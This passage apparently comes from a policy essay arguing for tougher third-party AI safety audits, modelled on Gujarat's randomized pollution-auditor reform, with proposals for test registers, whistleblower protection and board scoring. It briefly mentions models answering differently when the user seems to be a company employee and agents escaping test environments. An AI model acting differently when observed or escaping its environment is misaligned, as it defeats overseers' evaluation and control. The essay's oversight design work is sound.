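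They also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board the United States created to oversee company auditors after the Enron accounting scandal. It would set standards, inspect audits and withdraw accreditation. It could, for example, have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access.

The proposal has a wide range of co-authors, who did not all endorse every claim. Several work for organisations that could gain from it, including Apollo Research, METR (another model evaluator), SaferAI, Fathom and AIUC. That doesn't make the case for audits wrong, but the estimates of how soon the higher levels could be ready deserve more caution, because they also support a request for more funding.

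Who should pay for audits remains an open question. Brundage and colleagues argue that an auditor paid by its client may soften its findings to keep the work, even if the fee is fixed. At Level 3 they would require the money to come from another source. They list insurers, regulators, business customers and an industry levy as possible sources, but recommend none because there is so little evidence on how well each would work. They wanted to see progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. The law California passed in September still lets the assessed company pay.

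## Rules that make ratings harder to game, and whether they suit AI companies

South Africa's verification agencies charge the companies they assess, and so will the AI assessors that California plans to approve. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested what happens when someone other than the audited company picks and pays the auditor.

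### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting factories to submit a private auditor's report every year. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures water and air pollution, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. Under the original rules, factories hired and paid their auditors. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports, but everyone involved still thought the reports were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, usually less than a proper audit cost, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

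The experiment covered 473 factories, mostly textile plants, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 for new rules in 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees per factory.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. This kind of second, independent measurement is called a back-check.
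- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per factory, the next quarter 40,000 and the rest 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some factories under the old rules, without warning the auditors. This table shows the share of readings within the legal limit, calculated from the study's estimates:

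| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to the back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. The same audit firms reported more honestly at factories under the new rules than at those under the old ones, so the improvement did not come from hiring better auditors.

Under the old rules, auditors reported 73% of their airborne particle readings as between 75% and 100% of the limit. In the back-checks, only 19% of readings fell in that range. An auditor who invents a reading will probably choose one that passes without looking too good.

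Factories under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network behind the study, puts the reduction at 28%. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, and that increase could be due to chance.

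The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. Closure warnings and orders to cut off power made up less than 10% of its responses to factories slightly over the limit, but more than 70% of its responses to factories above ten times the limit. Honest reports therefore changed conduct mainly where a factory had reason to fear being closed or losing power.

### Why nobody can credit one part of the package

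Every factory under the new rules was subject to all of them at once, so the experiment can't show how much each rule contributed. The researchers judged their sample too small to test the rules separately, and they expected some to fail on their own. An auditor could take the higher fee and keep making up readings if nobody did back-checks. Even with back-checks, a reputation for leniency would still win clients unless auditors were assigned at random.

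The evidence on individual parts of the new rules is weaker. When the accuracy bonus began, the pollution that auditors reported under the new rules rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to what they reported under the old rules. But the bonus started everywhere at once, so something else could have caused the rise. Auditors also reported more accurately at factories under the old rules after a recent back-check at one of their clients, which suggests that back-checks had an effect of their own. The researchers call this evidence tentative.

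Gujarat extended the reform to the whole state in 2015. The regulator's software now assigns auditors at random, so neither auditors nor officials can choose who audits a factory. IGC's *Innovative regulations to reduce pollution*, from a research centre that helped pay for the experiment, lists random assignment, standard fees and random checks among the changes but does not mention a bonus. This set of rules resembles the experiment's first year. There is less direct evidence on accuracy for that year because the colleges had not yet back-checked any factories under the old rules.

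The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors. They estimate the cost at about $1,300 per factory and the benefit at $7,300, but call these figures far from definitive.

### The same package for an AI audit

Six AI companies are about to hire auditors under rules much like Gujarat's old ones. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to do so by 31 December 2026, under a voluntary accord with the American government. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't define who may audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs the firm that certified Anthropic, and so has a commercial interest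 in stricter requirements, but is right that the accord leaves these points undefined.

If AI companies followed Gujarat's new rules, an outside body would draw each company's auditor at random from a list of qualified firms, after removing any with a conflict of interest. One candidate for that body is an industry standards organization that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have been discussing. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that the talks followed a proposal by Google DeepMind's chief executive for a body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers. If the AI companies controlled this body, they would still be collectively choosing their own auditors. Leaving the choice to software, as Gujarat does, would help, provided someone independent decided which firms were on the list.

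The government's task force could assign auditors by lot instead, but it has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so a company could refuse the auditor it was given.

Each company would pay a fixed fee into a pool. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit with some internal access costs $1 million or more, so auditing the nine companies in the AI Safety Index would cost at least $9 million.

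Back-checking a fifth of nine companies would cover only two of them, so it would be better to repeat a fifth of the findings at every company. Suppose an audit has 50 findings and a second team repeats ten, chosen at random. If the auditor falsified five of the 50, the second team has a 69% chance of repeating at least one of those. If the auditor falsified only one, the chance is 20%, so the second team should always repeat the few findings that matter most. It would need the same access as the first team and should record its results before seeing the originals.

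A scorecard that takes no money from companies needs only the back-check. A second panel could recheck a random fifth of the grades using the same evidence, and the publisher could report how much the two panels' grades differed. This would require more money from donors but no access to the companies.

### Unannounced inspections

Factories in Gujarat knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters that day, but they didn't know when a back-check would happen. Some of the gap between the audit and back-check readings may therefore come from factories preparing for audits rather than auditors lying. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of surprise.

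Random inspections can be less effective than ones the regulator targets. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports another experiment in Gujarat, which doubled the rate of inspections at some factories and assigned the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. When the regulator chose where to go, it visited half of the factories less than once a year and might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times a year. In the paper's simulations, targeted inspections cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though the regulator had poor information.

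Random checks may work better on auditors than on factories. An ordinary inspection only shows whether one factory is clean, but back-checking an auditor's report on that factory also helps the regulator judge the auditor's reports on many others.

AI inspectors should therefore spend most of their time on the cases where they expect trouble, such as a model close to one of its developer's danger limits. A few random visits would still be worthwhile, because inspectors' expectations about AI may be as inaccurate as the Gujarat regulator's were.

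A surprise inspection of a public model needs only an ordinary customer account, which the scorecard's publisher can pay for. The account should not identify the tester. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the research group Transluce gave leading models the same tasks while varying who seemed to be asking. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to be an AI company's employee. Inside a company, an auditor could pick a recent release and ask for its complete test file the same day. The audit contract would have to allow this.

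### Rotation of auditors

Gujarat's old rules already made auditors rotate after three years, but 29% of readings were still falsely reported as compliant. This suggests that rotation does little when the client chooses the next auditor, because a lenient firm that has to leave one factory can expect work from another. The evidence is limited, though, because nobody compared factories with and without the three-year limit.

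Rotation also means losing what an auditor has learned about a client. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments should last longer than a year where auditors need time to learn a client's business, as in financial auditing. An AI company is at least as hard to learn as a set of accounts. A reasonable compromise would be a three-year term, after which the assigning body, not the company, picks the next auditor. The new auditor could begin by rechecking a few of the old one's findings, and the pool would pay for the extra time.

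Individual auditors may need to change clients sooner. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. The law professor Lilian Edwards told Krywko that this was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". The mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, warned that employees become almost friends with their auditors. An audit firm could replace its staff at a client one at a time, perhaps every six months, so the team keeps its knowledge of the company.

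### A public register of every test

A company that commissions several ratings can publish the best one. Gujarat's reform prevented this by giving each factory a single auditor. Where a company can still choose, it could be made to register each assessment before it begins.

Medicine offers some evidence that registration helps. In 2015 the health researchers Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin looked at large, publicly funded American trials of treatments for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with two of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their trials and say in advance what they would measure. Other things changed too, including which treatments were left to test, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

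An AI company and its tester would each file an entry in a register, naming the model version, the tester and the scope of the test. Requiring both entries would make a test harder to hide, because the company would need the tester's help. The company would later have to publish the result or explain why the test had stopped. Entries could stay sealed until the model's release, so that competitors learned nothing about unreleased products. The register would cost little, and the body that assigns auditors could run it.

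Tests that a company runs privately, like those on 27 versions that Meta tried before releasing Llama 4, would not appear in a register unless the leaderboard or tester also had to report them. To find any other private tests, an auditor would need to sample the company's computing records. To help expose lenient testers, the register should also show the tester's other business with the company. Brundage and colleagues propose a public register of such conflicts, and say that AEF-1, an early standard for AI evaluators, already requires them to disclose financial dependence.

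### Protecting and rewarding informants

In South Africa, the fronting disputes that reached the courts began with insiders, rivals or local business people. A reward could bring more insiders forward. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where informants can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, compared with 14% in industries where the government is not a major customer. The industries also differ in other ways, which may explain part of the gap.

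A scorecard has no fines to share, so rewards would have to come from donors or the audit pool. They would also have to be large, because an engineer with $2 million in company shares is unlikely to risk them for $50,000.

Protecting staff who talk to auditors may be more practical. The audit contract could forbid the company from punishing anyone for talking to the auditor, and release staff from non-disparagement agreements for that purpose. Auditors should interview staff without their managers present. Chiodo told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving none, and that auditors mainly need access to people.

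Some tips will be wrong or malicious, as some complaints about fronting are. A grader should not lower a score based on a tip alone, but can use the tip to decide which records to check first.

### Penalties for the auditor

Long before the experiment, Gujarat had the power to strike off dishonest auditors, yet many auditors still filed false reports. A penalty does little to deter false reporting if nobody checks the reports. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, which found that higher pay reduced corruption only when an audit was reasonably likely.

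Suppose an AI auditor can keep a client worth $1.5 million in future fees by softening one finding. A second team rechecks a fifth of the findings and would recognise a softened one half the time. The chance of exposure is then 10%, so the penalty has to exceed $15 million to outweigh the fees. Few specialist auditors could afford that. If the second team rechecked every serious finding, the chance would rise to 50% and a penalty just above $3 million would be enough.

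Random assignment is a cheaper remedy, because an auditor that can't win future work by pleasing a client has much less reason to soften its findings. Penalties are still useful against laziness and bribes. The assigning body could require each auditor to deposit a bond and remove auditors from the list after repeated failures. The penalty for an honest mistake should be far smaller than the penalty for concealing a finding, or auditors will avoid difficult clients and fill their reports with warnings.

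### Measuring outcomes instead of documents

In Surat, researchers took 344 factories that already had monitors sending live readings of their emissions and randomly put half of them into a market for pollution permits. According to J-PAL, the factories in the market emitted 20–30% less than the rest. Both groups had monitors, so the difference came from putting a price on the readings.

The neighbouring state of Maharashtra has tried something closer to a scorecard. Since 2017 it has given large factories one to five stars, based on government tests of their emissions, and published the ratings. Pilot results suggest that a publicly rated factory is more likely to receive a formal legal warning from the regulator. This is a change in the regulator's conduct and doesn't show that the air became cleaner.

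AI safety has no single measure as useful as chimney smoke is for pollution. Scorecards already measure one outcome, which is how hard it is to break a model's safeguards. Another is the number of incidents, such as an agent escaping its test environment. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the American task force has told AI companies to report incidents.

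Scoring companies by a simple count of incidents would penalize those that look hardest for them. Suppose one company reports 20 incidents and outsiders find 2 more, while another reports 3 and outsiders find 6 more. The second company has fewer known incidents, 9 against 22, but it reported only 33% of them, compared with 91% for the first. A scorecard could grade companies on that percentage and on how serious the incidents were. It would need a fixed definition of an incident, because otherwise a company could report hundreds of trivial ones to raise its percentage.

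An auditor would need a random sample of the model's real conversations and actions to estimate how many incidents nobody has reported. To protect users' privacy, the auditor's software could search the sample on the company's computers and let a person read only the suspicious parts. The audit pool could pay for this, because donors to a scorecard can't buy that kind of access.

### Secrecy, security and too few auditors

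AI companies have good reasons to restrict access. A stolen model could be dangerous, and a report on how to defeat its safeguards could help attackers. But auditors can do most of these checks without taking away a copy of the model. They can run tests on the company's computers and read sensitive files in a secure room.

Choosing who decides what the public may see is harder. Amodei would let Anthropic remove sensitive or proprietary information from evaluators' reports, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Edwards expects decisions about what to remove to be political and commercial rather than technical. The body that assigns auditors could make these decisions and publish how many passages it removed and why, but it would need its own security experts.

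Few people are qualified to audit AI companies. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs someone to match every role in the development team, which would rule out most existing firms. Better pay would help somewhat. The Gujarat experiment paid almost twice the usual fee, and more auditors applied than it could use. But those auditors were already certified, and higher fees can't produce new experts in AI security within a few months. Until there are more experts, the existing ones would be best used to recheck the most serious findings, while other auditors handle records and interviews.

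Some companies and politicians may also reject the available auditors. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement many of whose members worry about AI catastrophes. Each company could be allowed to reject one auditor without giving a reason. If it could reject several from a short list, it would in practice be choosing its auditor again.

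### How far the comparison with Gujarat holds

The AI Safety Index covers nine companies, compared with 473 factories in the experiment. Random assignment is weaker with so few, because an auditor who disappoints a client now may well be assigned to it again in three years. Repeating the experiment on nine companies could also detect only an overwhelming effect. Suppose four companies had the new rules and five had the old ones. If all five under the old rules had false audits and the other four had none, chance alone would produce that result one time in 126. But with one exception in each group, chance would produce a result at least that strong one time in six. A small industry does make thorough checking affordable. A second team could repeat every serious finding at all nine companies, which would be impractical for the tens of thousands of firms with B-BBEE certificates.

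A good safety grade brings an AI company little direct revenue, so the company has less reason to cheat than a supplier bidding for a state contract. It also has less reason to improve after an accurate bad grade. Gujarat's dirtiest factories cleaned up because the regulator could cut off their electricity, whereas the White House accord is voluntary. More accurate AI grades might therefore have little effect on the companies until customers, insurers or courts act on them. Once they do, gaming will become more profitable, so it makes sense to set up the checks beforehand.

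Most AI scorecards don't take money from the companies they grade, so they don't need Gujarat's central pool. Their main weakness is that their graders have too little information about the companies. The pool is much more relevant to certificates and to the auditors that the six companies are about to hire.

The rarity of the worst harms weakens the comparison most, because a back-checker in Gujarat could measure the pollution itself, but nobody can measure a catastrophe that has not happened. Even for lesser failures, tests give only a rough upper limit on how often they occur. If a model resists 3,000 independent attempts to misuse it, we can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 such attempts would succeed. A million attempts could still produce almost 1,000 successes. A back-check can therefore confirm that an auditor ran the tests honestly, but not that the tests were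 enough.

Because AI systems change within months, a certificate should name the exact version it covers and lapse when the company replaces that version. But AI systems are easier to recheck than factory emissions. Pollution varies from day to day, so two honest inspectors can get different readings from the same chimney. A company can store an exact copy of a model and its safeguards, and a second team can repeat the same test on it a year later. The model's answers would still vary somewhat at random, but the team could run the test many times.

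### A safety board scored on what it does

Under the accord, each of the six companies aims to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review the company's compliance. If a scorecard used the indicator "has an independent safety board", all six might soon get full marks on it, whatever their committees do.

A better indicator would start with the company's release decisions. The auditor would use the company's technical records, rather than the board's agenda, to list every major release in the past year, including models that only staff can use. The auditor would then choose the four hardest cases, meaning those in which test results came closest to the company's danger limits or employees objected in writing.

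Two outside reviewers would then read the full test file for each case, without knowing what the board decided, and write down what they would have required. Their answers would provide a check on the board's decisions. A board that approves everything would get no credit if the reviewers would have stopped some of the releases, and a careful company would not lose points just because its board had nothing to object to.

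Hazel and Rowan are two invented AI companies. Hazel has a board of well-known experts with a written right to veto any release. Rowan has an advisory committee that its chief executive can overrule. Under the old indicator, Hazel gets full marks and Rowan gets none. The table shows their scores on the new one:

| Check on each of the four cases | Points per case | Hazel | Rowan |
|---|---|---|---|
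| The board had the complete test results at least ten working days before release | 1 | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| The reviewers would not have been stricter than the board | 2 | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| The company met the board's conditions before release | 2 | No conditions set | 4 of 6 |
| Total | | 5 of 12 (42%) | 14 of 18 (78%) |

Hazel's board usually received the results too late and never set a condition, although the reviewers would have set conditions in two cases. Rowan's committee set conditions in three cases, and the company met them in two. The last check, whether the company met the conditions, doesn't count when there are none, but the scorecard should then list the board's power as untested. A release that the board never saw would score zero out of five.

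The new indicator gives no points for the board's existence, its charter or its members' reputations, because a company can acquire all of these without giving the board any influence. It also gives no points for the number of objections, because a company could arrange for its board to demand changes that the engineers had already made. A company could still earn two points by meeting a condition like this, so the auditor should check when the work began and ignore any condition that changed nothing.

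With only four cases, one decision can change the score substantially. Rowan would have scored 89% if it had met its remaining condition, and 67% if it had ignored another. The scorecard should therefore report broad score bands and add cases each year. Two reviewers spending three days on each case would need 24 working days per company, or 216 for nine companies, which is about one specialist's working year.

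The reviewers would have to see confidential files, but the public would need only the totals and the number of conditions each company met or ignored. A company that refused access would score zero. That would be harsh on a company with a good board and cautious lawyers, so the scorecard should mark the zero as "access refused" to distinguish it from the zero of a company that ignored its board.
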